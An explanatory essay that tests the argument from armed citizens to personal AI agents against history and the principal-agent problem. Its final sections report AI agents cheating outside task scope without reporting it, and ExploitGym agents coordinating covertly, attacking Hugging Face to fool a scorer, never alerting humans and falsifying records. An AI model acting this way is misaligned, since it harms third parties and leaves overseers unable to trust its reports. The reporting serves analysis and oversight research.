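# Where the comparison between armed citizens and personal AI agents breaks down

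## What is the argument from armed citizens to personal AI agents?

The armed-citizen argument holds that widespread ownership of arms keeps rulers from governing by force. Americans know it best through the US Constitution's Second Amendment, in force since 1791, which protects "the right of the people to keep and bear arms". The idea is older than the amendment, and Kallberg (2018), in *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons*, finds it in the French philosopher Montesquieu, who saw armed citizens as a counterweight to tyranny. In the last few years, several technologists, investors and gun-rights writers have applied it to artificial intelligence. They argue that if everyone had powerful AI of their own, no government or company could use AI to dominate everyone else. Companies have meanwhile begun to promise each customer a personal AI agent, a system that does things for its user as well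 as answering questions. The argument can now therefore be made about a specific technology, with personal agents taking the place of citizens' guns.

### The argument in steps

The version about weapons goes roughly like this:

1. A ruler who alone holds weapons can govern by force, because nobody can make him pay for it.
2. When ordinary people hold weapons too, coercing them costs the ruler soldiers, time and authority, and the cost rises with the number of armed people.
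3. A ruler who foresees that cost stays within limits that the people will accept. One who does not foresee it may lose power.
4. Some holders will use their weapons to rob and kill, but other armed people keep them in check.

Conclusion: the law should leave arms in many hands.

With "AI agent" in place of "rifle", it becomes:

1. A government or company that alone holds powerful AI can dominate everyone else, because nobody can see through its moves or answer them.
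2. When ordinary people have agents of comparable strength, dominating them costs more, since their agents can detect manipulation, contest decisions and repair the weak points that an attacker would use.
3. A government or company that foresees that cost stays within limits that the people will accept.
4. Some holders will use their agents to cheat and attack, but other people's agents keep them in check.

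Conclusion: the law should leave powerful AI in many hands.

Substituting AI agents for arms replaces "govern by force" with the vaguer "dominate", because most of what an AI agent does for a citizen has nothing to do with violence. It also adds "of comparable strength" to the second step. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because a weak agent may be worth very little against a strong one.

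Steps 1 to 3 concern rulers and step 4 concerns neighbours, so they need separate evidence. Someone may believe that arming a population restrains its government but leads to more murders, and someone else may believe the reverse. Writers on both sides tend to treat the two claims as one.

The first step of the AI version has support from outside the gun debate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, warns that systems which help a government analyse vast streams of data could also be used for surveillance and social control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence over their own institutions, goes further and suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict civil unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. Both are forecasts, but they make the first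 step the least contested part of the argument. People mostly disagree about whether giving citizens agents would help.

### What a personal AI agent is

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps on behalf of one person. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent keeps choosing actions until it reaches a goal or hits a limit. It carries out each action with the tools it has (a browser, an email account, a payment card, a program that runs code) and uses the result to choose the next one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company, describes his own agent in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026. It monitors his sleep, gives him feedback as he trains, plans recipes for weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. He wants everyone to have an agent that works "24/7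 on your behalf".

The holder is the person a weapon or an agent ought to work for. The holder of a rifle is usually the person who owns it, keeps it and fires it. An agent also has a supplier, the company or state that runs the agent, updates it or can withdraw it. Unlike a gunmaker, whose involvement ends once it has sold the gun, an AI supplier usually stays involved, because the agent runs on the supplier's machines and the holder reaches it over the internet.

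People can at least partly avoid depending on a supplier by running an open-weight model. The AI model inside an agent consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer can keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change the model. The industry often uses the looser term "open source" for published weights; Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, explain it as putting a technology's building blocks up for download so that developers can use and modify them. A person who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't depend on any company's continued goodwill, but gives up some capability. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year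 behind the leading closed ones. Whether that lag matters depends on how much a stronger model can do to a weaker one, which is still unsettled.

Compute, the computing capacity needed to train or run AI models, has no good counterpart among rifles. Rifles of the same make are equally accurate whatever their owners' wealth, but a richer person can run an agent for longer and in more copies, so two people with the same model may still be badly matched. Zuckerberg relies on this when he discusses crime, writing that defenders such as the police and the military will have more compute and will therefore get more intelligence from the same models that everyone else has.

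### Who draws the comparison, and how far they take it

An early version of the argument is Dylan Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, written for the website American Thinker in September 2023. Dean argues that if two countries fire nuclear weapons at each other, both lose, and a second bomb does nothing to stop the first, so safety depends on keeping the bombs with a few rational owners. But a second gun can stop the first gunman. Dean concludes that spreading guns lowers the danger from them, because the result is tyranny if only the state has them and plunder if only criminals do. He thinks intelligence works the same way, as when a defendant gets a lawyer to match the prosecutor, so the public needs AI that stays close to what large corporations have. He wants the government not to regulate AI and donors to pay for open models, and he names two from that year, Llama 2 and StableLM, which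 people could run on their own machines.

Dean offers no data on guns. In his central example, he writes that the best answer to a mass shooter is another person with a gun, "either a civilian or law ...". If that person can be a police officer, the example supports letting only the police carry guns as much as it supports his own proposal.

Guillaume Verdon comes closest to making the armed-citizen argument itself. Verdon is a physicist who founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI, and launched "effective accelerationism", a movement for rapid and largely unregulated technological progress. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, a video interview from December 2024, includes a chapter on the question "A Second Amendment for AI?", and the magazine describes his aim as keeping artificial general intelligence out of the control of any single corporation or government. He explains his reasoning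 at more length in The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025). He argues that if only the government and a few companies close to it may have AI, tyranny will follow, because people who seek power will find the opportunity too good to pass up. His remedy is to make sure that individuals can buy and control AI that is capable enough to deter them, which he calls "a deterrence similar to the Second Amendment".

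Verdon also tries to explain why AI should do the job of a gun. He says violence today has been "largely intellectualized or virtualized", in that whoever can predict how people behave can steer them without physical force. He concludes that people need AI to strengthen their scepticism, and that it has to be AI "that we own and control personally", because whoever runs a central system could bias its users' thinking without being detected.

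Verdon's version of the argument relies on a different mechanism. A rifle deters attackers because it can hurt them, whereas Verdon's AI protects its holder by making him harder to fool, much as a lock makes a house harder to enter. A lock can also deter, because attackers may not bother to try it, but those who do try lose only their effort. This weakens the argument's second step, which is that attempts at domination will bring heavy losses. One advantage of this kind of protection is that, like a lock, it does not frighten other people.

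Verdon returned to the theme in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an a16z podcast debate with Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits from it.

Gun-rights advocates also make the comparison. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a gun-rights newsletter issue from the summer of 2026, calls AI the frontier of the Second Amendment in its headline. The issue responds to a 20-day period when the public had no open access to Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It objects that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are letting the government influence decisions about their models, and it considers the precedent worse for freedom than any gun control law. People usually defend technology as a kind of speech, under the First Amendment. Open Source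 Defense thinks the Second Amendment fits better as technology grows more dangerous, because that amendment accepts the danger and still holds that "dangerous technology should be decentralized." The group wants the same reasoning applied to the rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI.

The newsletter's candour about danger is a strength, but its evidence is less well chosen. Its main example is the internet, which governments left mostly unregulated and which, by its estimate, has given consumers benefits worth tens of trillions of dollars or more. That is evidence of prosperity, but it has little bearing on whether the internet restrained any ruler. A reader's comment under the issue gets closer to the problem. The reader writes that the campaigners who fought governments over encryption won mainly because nobody could stop the software, and less because of their legal arguments. Governments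 can easily put pressure on AI companies that run at a loss and need enormous physical resources, but they can't easily do the same to open-weight models on people's own machines.

*The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025) comes least close to making this argument, although its title suggests it most strongly. Katherine Boyle, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, observes that the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 to grant a right to a specific technology, though the First does mention the press. "Technology, by its very nature, is force", she writes, and Americans owe their success to a belief that they may use it freely, for expression, for leverage and if necessary for force. But her historical examples are mostly about arming the state. They include the Polaris missile, which Lockheed built in California, and the Department of Defense's purchase of 72 percent of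 all integrated circuits in 1965, a figure she takes from Chris Miller's *Chip War*. She does not discuss AI agents, and the technology in her essay makes the nation strong against its enemies, whereas the armed-citizen argument is about people who are strong enough to resist their own government.

Kallberg, writing from the US military academy at West Point, made a related argument about cyber weapons before any of them. He claims that individual Americans could invoke the Second Amendment to own these weapons, meaning software that can do damage through computer networks, but that large corporations could not. A militiaman, a citizen called up to fight alongside other citizens, risks his life and owes loyalty to the state he defends, whereas a big company would survive a lost cyber battle and has ties abroad. Kallberg compares such a company to a rich landowner who arms his workers to build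 a private army. By that reasoning, it matters a great deal whether a personal agent really belongs to its holder or its supplier. Terzian (2013), in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, argued that robotic weapons could count in law as "Arms", but that is a separate question from whether owning them would restrain anybody.

### The balance of power without the guns

Zuckerberg's essay makes a wider case, without appealing to gun rights. He first made it in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in late July 2026, which Gazetteer SF's hostile commentary *Asshole shrugged* quotes at some length. He argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond human capacity, would have to put some people's values above others' and could never be benevolent to everyone. He therefore thinks safety has to come from a balance of power. If many people and businesses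 each have agents that pursue their goals, they will check one another as competitors do in a market, and they will also check companies and governments. He applies the same reasoning to courtrooms and computer security. He also starts from the liberal idea that people hold all rights and give up some of them for the common good, and concludes that the state should restrict personal superintelligence only when it truly must. He promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a person's agent knows.

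Up to this point the essay closely resembles the argument for armed citizens, but the two differ over the state. Zuckerberg wants "a balance of power that favors individuals", but he also wants the defenders who keep bad actors in check to always have "a greater balance of power and resources". He proposes that the leading AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. A believer in armed citizens would find this strange, since it gives the ruler the better weapon first. Zuckerberg admits that freedom and a capable government are in tension in any democracy. His answer works if the government is a defender, but if the government is itself the threat, early access makes things worse and most of the protection has to come from the private mode.

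Commentators have pointed to his motives. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Meta*, argues that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one, and Gazetteer SF reports that the company is spending over $65 million to fight state AI regulation. Other proponents have business interests too. Verdon sells AI hardware, and Boyle's firm and Open Source Defense both invest in start-ups. An interested party can still be right, but much of the case for giving everyone powerful AI comes from people who would supply it. Views within Meta also differ. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from Common Dreams, reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself and has called for the whole industry to leave its default path, though he too wants all humans to end up with greater agency.

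The best-known reply to the op-ed makes the gun comparison that Zuckerberg did not. Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, likens the plan to giving 8.3 billion people very big guns in the hope that the good ones outshoot the bad, and doubts that so many players would ever reach a stable balance. In the full text, which Open Forum reprints as *Balance of terror*, he adds that the alternative to open access is careful regulation by elected governments, and that calling this authoritarian is a sleight of hand. The first objection challenges step 4, the claim about neighbours, and the second challenges step 1. A believer in armed citizens can answer the second by saying that governments stay accountable partly because people can resist them, so one cannot take that accountability for granted while removing the means of resistance.

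### How to test an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy takes a known case that had a certain result, points to a new case that resembles it, and predicts the same result. Resemblance alone does not prove the prediction, which is good to the extent that the causes of the first result are present again. Any two cases differ in endless ways, and most of the differences are irrelevant. A difference matters only if it removes a cause of the first result, and even then the prediction may hold if something else in the new case has the same effect.

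The rival comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons, shows how the test works. Some leaders have proposed governing AI as the world governs nuclear technology; António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objects that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. That difference matters because inspection works best when there are few places to inspect. Dean rejects the same comparison on the ground that a second bomb cannot stop the first. This is also a point about causes, but he does not examine his own comparison in the same way.

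Guns are metal and agents are software, but that difference alone changes none of the four steps, because nobody ever thought that rulers feared the metal. But a rifle also sits in its holder's house, so a ruler who wants it back has to send someone to fetch it. An agent on a supplier's computer lacks this protection. If the protection mattered for guns, the important difference is where the thing sits and who can switch it off.

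A serious difference is that a gun fires only when a person decides to fire it. Citizens turn their weapons on a ruler only when enough of them are angry enough to risk their lives, so the size of a revolt is some indication of how badly he governs. The ruler, in turn, needs soldiers to fire his rifles. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government therefore cannot do too much harm to the people from whom it draws its police and army, and that police and soldiers can refuse an order. AI that acts without a person's decision weakens both restraints, the one on revolt and the one on the ruler. The second step of the argument assumed that coercion is hard, and it was hard partly because a ruler had to find people willing to do it.

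Kallberg, writing about the law and without AI agents in mind, draws the same distinction. He puts rifles among the arms citizens may own and claymore mines among the "dangerous and unusual" weapons they may not, partly because a mine, once set, goes off without anyone deciding that it should.

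## What does the history of armed citizens show, and under what conditions?

Whether the analogy holds depends on what made armed citizens effective. People commonly draw half a dozen lessons from this history, most of which go back to a few texts from 1788 to 1954. Each lesson came with a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat the lesson.

### A militia of half a million

The best-known calculation comes from James Madison, a Virginian politician and later president. In *Federalist 46*, published in January 1788, he defended the new US Constitution against opponents who feared that the federal government would build up an army and crush the states. Madison thought this absurd, since voters would have to elect traitors for years and quietly watch the army grow. But he assumed for the sake of argument that it would happen, and calculated the result.

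Madison reckoned that a country can keep at most one hundredth of its people in a standing army, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, facing a militia of nearly half a million citizens. The militia would outnumber the army by between about 17 to 1 and 20 to 1. His fractions imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, a quarter of them able to fight, so he was counting on at least two-thirds of the people who could fight to turn out.

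Madison sets conditions in the same sentence that counts half a million militiamen. They have officers from their own ranks, they fight for liberties they share, and they are "united and conducted by governments possessing their affections and confidence", meaning the states. He says that the peoples of Europe might be able to throw off their rulers with weapons alone. If they also had local governments of their own choosing, and officers appointed by those governments, he is certain that every tyranny in Europe would soon fall.

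His argument depends on both sides carrying much the same musket, which in 1788 was presumably too obvious to mention. Regular soldiers had more cannon and far more training, but seventeen muskets against one was still a serious threat. His calculation also counts each man once, which does not work for software that anyone can copy.

Madison's evidence was the war Americans had just won against Britain, but it supports him less well than he suggests. At Camden, South Carolina, in August 1780, most of the militia ran from the British line, many without firing. Five months later, at Cowpens, the American commander asked his militiamen to fire only a couple of volleys before falling back behind trained soldiers, and he won. The British surrender at Yorktown, which effectively decided the war, required George Washington's regular army, a French army and a French fleet. The militia was more useful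 between battles, when it controlled areas the British had marched through and pressured neighbours who favoured the king.

In number 29 of *The Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton calls training the whole militia futile and harmful, because even tolerable skill takes time and practice: "It is not a day, or even a week, that will suffice". Madison, writing under the same pseudonym, argues in a later essay that half a million militiamen could beat an army, although Hamilton had already told readers that most of them would never be properly trained.

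Hamilton also expected the militia to fight for the government. In *Federalist No. 28*, he wrote that if a small part of a state rebelled, militiamen from the rest of it could suppress the revolt, and he presumed that they would do their duty. But shortly before, in 1786, many Massachusetts militiamen had refused to march against indebted farmers who were closing the courts, and the governor relied instead on a force that Boston merchants helped pay for. A call to arms therefore depended on whether people believed in the cause. This limited both rebels and governors, though a government with enough money could partly get around it by paying for another force.

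### Cheap weapons and costly ones

Orwell discussed the condition about muskets in *You and the Atom Bomb*, which the weekly Tribune published in October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima. He complained that the newspapers had ignored the most urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it is to make. He proposed as a general rule that an age tends towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, but "when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, the common people have a chance." He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

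The rule concerns supply as much as price. People could make a flintlock musket almost anywhere. In 1775 British troops in Massachusetts went after the colonists' gunpowder, which was harder to replace than their muskets. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could easily move it, so a rebel refused by one seller could find another. Orwell thought every advance after the rifle favoured the state over the individual. By his count, only five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and three in 1945.

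Orwell admits that there will be exceptions, and that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". The exceptions include China, which had gunpowder by the ninth century but kept its emperors until 1912, and England, where longbowmen fought for kings. Democracy also spread while industry was making ordinary workers more valuable to their rulers, and Orwell does not try to separate that effect from the rifle's.

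Another weakness of Orwell's examples is that most involve foreign or distant rulers. The Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans fought mainly against foreign empires, and he claims only that they sometimes succeeded. The American colonists were fighting a government across an ocean. A foreign army can decide that a country is not worth the trouble and go home, but a domestic ruler who gives up may lose his life, so he will endure much more to stay in power. Orwell's main example of cheap weapons working against rulers at home is the French Revolution. His rule is plausible as a claim about how much resistance can hurt a ruler, but there is much less evidence that it explains which countries become free.

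People still apply it, including to AI. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) recalls that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in November 2022. He now sees some hope that language models will end up closer to muskets, because more developers can build them and useful ones run on local machines. He also thinks that design can reverse a technology's natural tendency. Photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents spread forbidden documents, but a copier that marks its pages lets the authorities trace a copy to the machine and even to its user.

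### The share of people under arms

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski asked who does the fighting, a question Orwell's rule doesn't address. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he argued that how a society organises for war determines who can use violence, which in turn shapes its inequalities. According to the summary of the book in History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he held that economic power ultimately comes from the power to compel people by force.

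His best-known measure is the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves under arms. Rulers need ordinary people when the ratio is high, and so have to treat them better. When it is low, a small class of fighters can live off everyone else, particularly if it can put down revolts easily. By Madison's figures, the ratio is 1 percent for the standing army and 17 to 20 percent for the militia.

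The ruler gives way here mainly because he wants people to fight for him, and only partly because he fears they will fight against him, so the mechanism differs from deterrence. *Rewarding Sacrifice* (Levy 2012) describes an exchange in which citizens risk their lives and pay taxes, and the state gives them protection and rights in return. Its examples include the opportunities the GI Bill gave American veterans after the Second World War and the lowering of the US voting age during the Vietnam War. Levy offers his account of how the exchange varies as hypotheses for others to test.

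Ancient Greece offers a test of sorts, because it had many cities and they fought often. Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, finds that Athens fits the idea well:

- In 508 BCE Sparta briefly seized the city. Reforms at about that time created new districts for voting and conscription, and a citizen army won victories soon afterwards.
- In 482 BCE Athens built another 100 warships, and a fleet of that size needed poorer citizens to row it.
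- In 462/1 BCE the old aristocratic council lost most of its power.

Scheidel warns that his account is deliberately one-sided. In a smaller, clearer case, the oligarchs of Mytilene armed the common people in 427 BCE, and the people then demanded a fair distribution of food.

Other cities fit the pattern badly. Aegina, a small island with up to 70 warships, seems to have remained an oligarchy. Corinth was apparently fairly oligarchic too, yet it sent more ships against the Persians than any city except Athens. Scheidel also cites a survey of 283 civil conflicts in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE. Outside powers were involved in 204 of them, so few cities were free enough from outside interference to show what arming the people would have done by itself.

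Communist states are a harder problem for the theory. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared countries by the number of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people and found that Marxist governments kept unusually large forces. Their citizens did not get free elections in return. The article suggests that the type of regime determines the size of the army, whereas a simple reading of Andreski would suggest the reverse. Conscripts under strict obedience raise the share of people in the military without gaining any say over how the army is used, and Andreski himself expected mass armies of this kind to bring more inequality, according to History News Network. He also worried about the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed people.

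The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to citizens' demands. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and looked for dates after which those sizes shifted. They found no significant general rise after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution's idea of a "nation in arms" with creating the mass army. Armies grew after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and shrank after 1970, as cruise missiles developed. In a more direct test, countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Onorato and his colleagues are more confident that railways caused the rise than that missiles caused the fall.

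If rulers made concessions because they needed millions of soldiers, better missiles weaken the bargain even if citizens keep all their rights. The same research also complicates Madison's comparison. Before railways, an army of hundreds of thousands struggled to feed itself, so his militia of half a million could hardly have gathered in one place. They would have had to resist where they lived, which would have helped them in a long war of harassment but hurt them in any single battle.

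### Rifles at home in Switzerland and Iraq

Switzerland is the usual example of a free country whose citizens keep military rifles at home. They keep them as members of a state militia. The state conscripts the men, trains them, appoints their officers and issues the rifles. Small Arms Survey's *From Chaos to Coherence?* (2004) reports that Finland also relied on a militia, with 435,000 reservists and only 27,000 people on active duty, but kept its rifles in locked depots and issued them only for duty and exercises. Soldiers who retired could not keep theirs.

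Finland is no less free than Switzerland, so the Swiss practice of keeping militia rifles at home probably explains little of the freedom they share. A better explanation is that both have a trained body of citizens under an elected government. But neither militia has had to resist its own government in modern times, and home storage might matter a great deal if one ever did. Even so, the Swiss government has kept some control over supply. In 2007 it decided to take back the ammunition that militiamen had stored with their rifles.

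Iraq is the usual counterexample, because Saddam Hussein ruled for more than 23 years even though civilians owned plenty of guns. The evidence on ownership is weaker than people tend to assume. In March 2003 The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi public well-armed and wary* put Iraq among the most heavily armed societies in the world, on a level with Yemen and Somalia, but nobody had counted the guns. Small Arms Survey estimated that civilians owned about 3.2 million before the war, or 13 for every 100 people, by assuming that Iraqis were armed roughly as people in Lebanon and Jordan were. It considered that level neither high nor unusually low by international standards. Its larger figure of 7 to 8 million includes weapons from the army, which had just collapsed. Small Arms Survey (2005) still thought an accurate count would probably have to wait until the fighting eased.

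Even the lower figure means that private guns were common under a brutal dictatorship, but several things limited the danger they posed to the regime. According to Small Arms Survey, politically loyal Sunnis could reportedly get a licence for 150 dollars and then buy as many guns as they liked, while Kurds relied on smuggling and corrupt officials and Shi'ites on illegal sources. The army also kept most of the heavy weapons, according to openDemocracy's *Wanted in Iraq*. When Shi'ites and Kurds rose in 1991, the army crushed them with tanks and helicopters. The Kurds had organised fighters of their own, but they won lasting autonomy only with the help of foreign air cover.

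In any case, many Iraqis kept guns to protect themselves from one another. The Christian Science Monitor found people in Baghdad who feared a repeat of the chaos of 1991, and it reported that the ruling Baath Party was handing out new assault rifles as the American invasion approached. A ruler has little reason to collect his subjects' guns if he expects them to use those guns against burglars and each other.

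Iraq therefore refutes the claim that guns are enough. It does not show that guns made no difference, because nobody knows how Saddam would have treated an unarmed population, and a dictator may allow guns because he already feels safe. After his fall, millions of army weapons passed into private hands, but the new armed powers were the militias of religious, regional and political leaders, which had about 110,000 fighters by early 2004.

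### People left without arms

Iraq's licences fit a much older pattern of governments arming the groups they trust and keeping weapons from the rest. The US Militia Act of 1792 enrolled free, able-bodied white men, and one of the militia's jobs in the South was to keep enslaved people in slavery. An armed citizenry therefore made resistance more dangerous for the enslaved.

Levy explains how excluding a group from military service lowers its standing, even without violence. If a society treats service as the mark of a full citizen, people who serve can use it to gain jobs, prestige and political influence that excluded groups can't get this way. Most armies barred women from the battlefield, which made men the accepted authorities on war and peace. In Israel, excluding Palestinian citizens raised the standing of Jewish immigrants from Muslim countries who did serve. Groups that serve on unequal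 terms gain less, and Levy counts the US military among the institutions that historically entrenched the inferior position of Black Americans.

Disarming a group can lower its standing, but low standing can also lead to disarmament, since a government usually disarms people it already distrusts. Most people in today's democracies own no gun and have never served in the military, yet they have the same right to vote as those who do or have. Being unarmed lowers a group's standing when rights depend on having arms or serving in the military and other groups meet that condition.

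### Private misuse

All of this concerns rulers. The claim about neighbours, that people can live with the crimes some gun owners commit, depends on how much harm one person can do. In April 2002 a 19-year-old entered his former school in Erfurt, Germany, and killed 16 people with guns he owned legally (Small Arms Survey, *Fewer Blanks*, 2003). It was a national catastrophe, and close to the most harm that one person with ordinary firearms usually does. He had to be in the building and aim at one victim after another, and the police could end the attack by reaching him.

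Many countries consider even that too much and restrict guns accordingly, so calling it "tolerable" is a political judgement. That judgement also assumes a working state. Small Arms Survey reports that gun murders in Baghdad rose dramatically after the regime fell in 2003, through revenge as well as ordinary crime, and that the violence made legitimate authority harder to restore.

Orwell saw this problem with his rule. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might equally have "plunged us back into barbarism". A cheap weapon gives ordinary people a chance against their rulers, but whether they can also survive one another depends on how much damage each weapon does.

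### Six lessons and their conditions

| Lesson | Condition it depended on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arms raise the price of ruling by force | Weapons are cheap, and citizens' weapons are roughly equal to the ruler's | Orwell's muskets and rifles; in Iraq the army kept most of the heavy weapons |
| Force stays political | Weapons work only if people agree to use them | Massachusetts militiamen who refused to march in 1786 |
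| Organisation counts for more than possession | Citizens have leaders, training and institutions that they trust | Madison's state governments; Camden and Cowpens; Finland's locked depots |
| Whoever controls supply controls the force | Holders cannot easily make, store or replace what they need | Gunpowder in 1775; Swiss ammunition; by contrast, rifles that rebels could smuggle |
| Those left unarmed lose standing | Arms or service earn rights, and other groups have them | The Militia Act of 1792; Levy on excluded groups |
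| Private misuse is tolerable | Each misuser can do only limited harm, and a working state can stop him | Erfurt in 2002; Baghdad after the regime fell |

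## Does an AI agent do only what its holder wants?

A musket makes no decisions of its own, so when militiamen in Massachusetts stayed at home in 1786, their muskets stayed there too. An AI agent also needs a person to start it, but it then makes most of the decisions itself. It chooses how to pursue its goal, and in 2026 some agents also pursued goals that nobody had given them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, has shown how much choice an AI agent can have over its methods. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and gave OpenAI's models one objective, to take control of the network's research systems, without suggesting a method. Two versions of OpenAI's Astra model succeeded in every completed run, designing their own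 experiments and building their own tools, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer Astra version typically worked for more than 15 hours. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and told them to attack the network, so the result shows skill rather than disobedience. But a person who had started such an agent would have had little idea what it was doing hours later.

### How delegation goes wrong

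Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever hands over a job, and the agent is whoever does it, whether that is a lawyer, a builder or a piece of software. Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit and tells her AI agent to get it back. The problem builds up in steps:

1. She delegates because the agent knows the rules better and works faster. For the same reason, she is badly placed to judge its work.
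2. The agent has information that she lacks. It may find out that she has no valid ground for appeal. She also doesn't know how it behaves when an honest approach fails. Economists call this hidden information.
3. The agent does things that she does not see. If it wins the appeal with an invented doctor's letter, its summary may say only that it "submitted supporting evidence". This is hidden action.
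4. Her instructions are imperfect. "Get my benefit back" does not rule out forgery. She could add that, but she can't list every wrong turn in advance, and a longer task has more of them.
5. She could approve each step herself, but then she would spend the time she wanted to save. She therefore checks a few steps, and the rest depend on how the developer trained the agent.

A hired soldier is a closer comparison to an AI agent than a rifle is. A rifle can jam or misfire, but it doesn't look for another way to hit the target, as a soldier does. The soldier also interprets his orders, fills in what they leave out, sees things his employer can't, and reports back in his own words.

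Hidden action is easy to find in current models. AISI tests for one form, which it calls cheating, in which a model goes outside the scope of its task to get a result. Every model AISI tested for this attempted it, though that doesn't mean they cheat most of the time. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and it often did not appear in their chain of thought, the running notes a model writes as it works. Asking an agent what it did is therefore a poor way to find out.

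### Machiavelli's hired soldiers

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote the classic attack on hired soldiers in chapter 12 of *The Prince*, which he drafted in 1513. He had served the city of Florence, which, like most Italian states, rented its armies from professional captains. He thought a ruler who relied on such men would never be secure, because they were disunited and undisciplined, and a small wage would not make them willing to die for him. He also thought that an able captain would seek his own greatness, by turning on his employer or by attacking others against his employer's wishes, while a captain without ability would lose the war.

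Machiavelli's examples include Francesco Sforza, whom Milan hired to fight Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then joined them against Milan and made himself its duke. Machiavelli concluded that a state should arm its own people, as Rome and Sparta had done and as the Swiss still did.

Machiavelli was an early source of the armed-citizen argument, but his reasoning makes it hard to extend to AI. He wanted citizens to carry the weapons themselves because anyone who fights on another's behalf has purposes of his own. A citizen with a personal agent is in some ways more like Milan, which hired the mercenary Francesco Sforza and was later taken over by him, than like a Swiss citizen carrying his own pike. A ruler who relies on AI agents has the same problem, though he can pay more people to check them.

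Machiavelli overstated his case. An employer with enough money, patience and severity could often manage hired soldiers. Venice paid its captains well and gave them long contracts, and in 1432 it beheaded one whom it suspected of treachery. It kept the captain Bartolomeo Colleoni in its service for about twenty years, until his death. Florence adopted Machiavelli's plan for a citizen militia in 1506, but the militia fled at Prato in 1512.

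The comparison fails here because an AI agent receives no pension and does not fear execution. Its developer shapes its conduct through training, an influence that no prince had over a captain. Machiavelli complained that mercenaries did too little because they wanted to live and keep being paid, whereas the AI agents that caused trouble in 2026 mostly tried too hard. They were trying to pass tests, and nothing in the evidence suggests that any of them wanted to rule. Their conduct was closer to that of Machiavelli's captain who attacks third parties against his employer's wishes than to Sforza's betrayal.

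### What agents did unasked in 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

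In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the message board and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

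The agents attacked a real company mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the hidden codes, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did this, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes.

The agents were told clearly enough to use only the specified weakness. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But none alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that even considered it. Agents also falsified parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts.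 The cases the investigators found were small trials, but anyone checking an agent's work relies on records like these.

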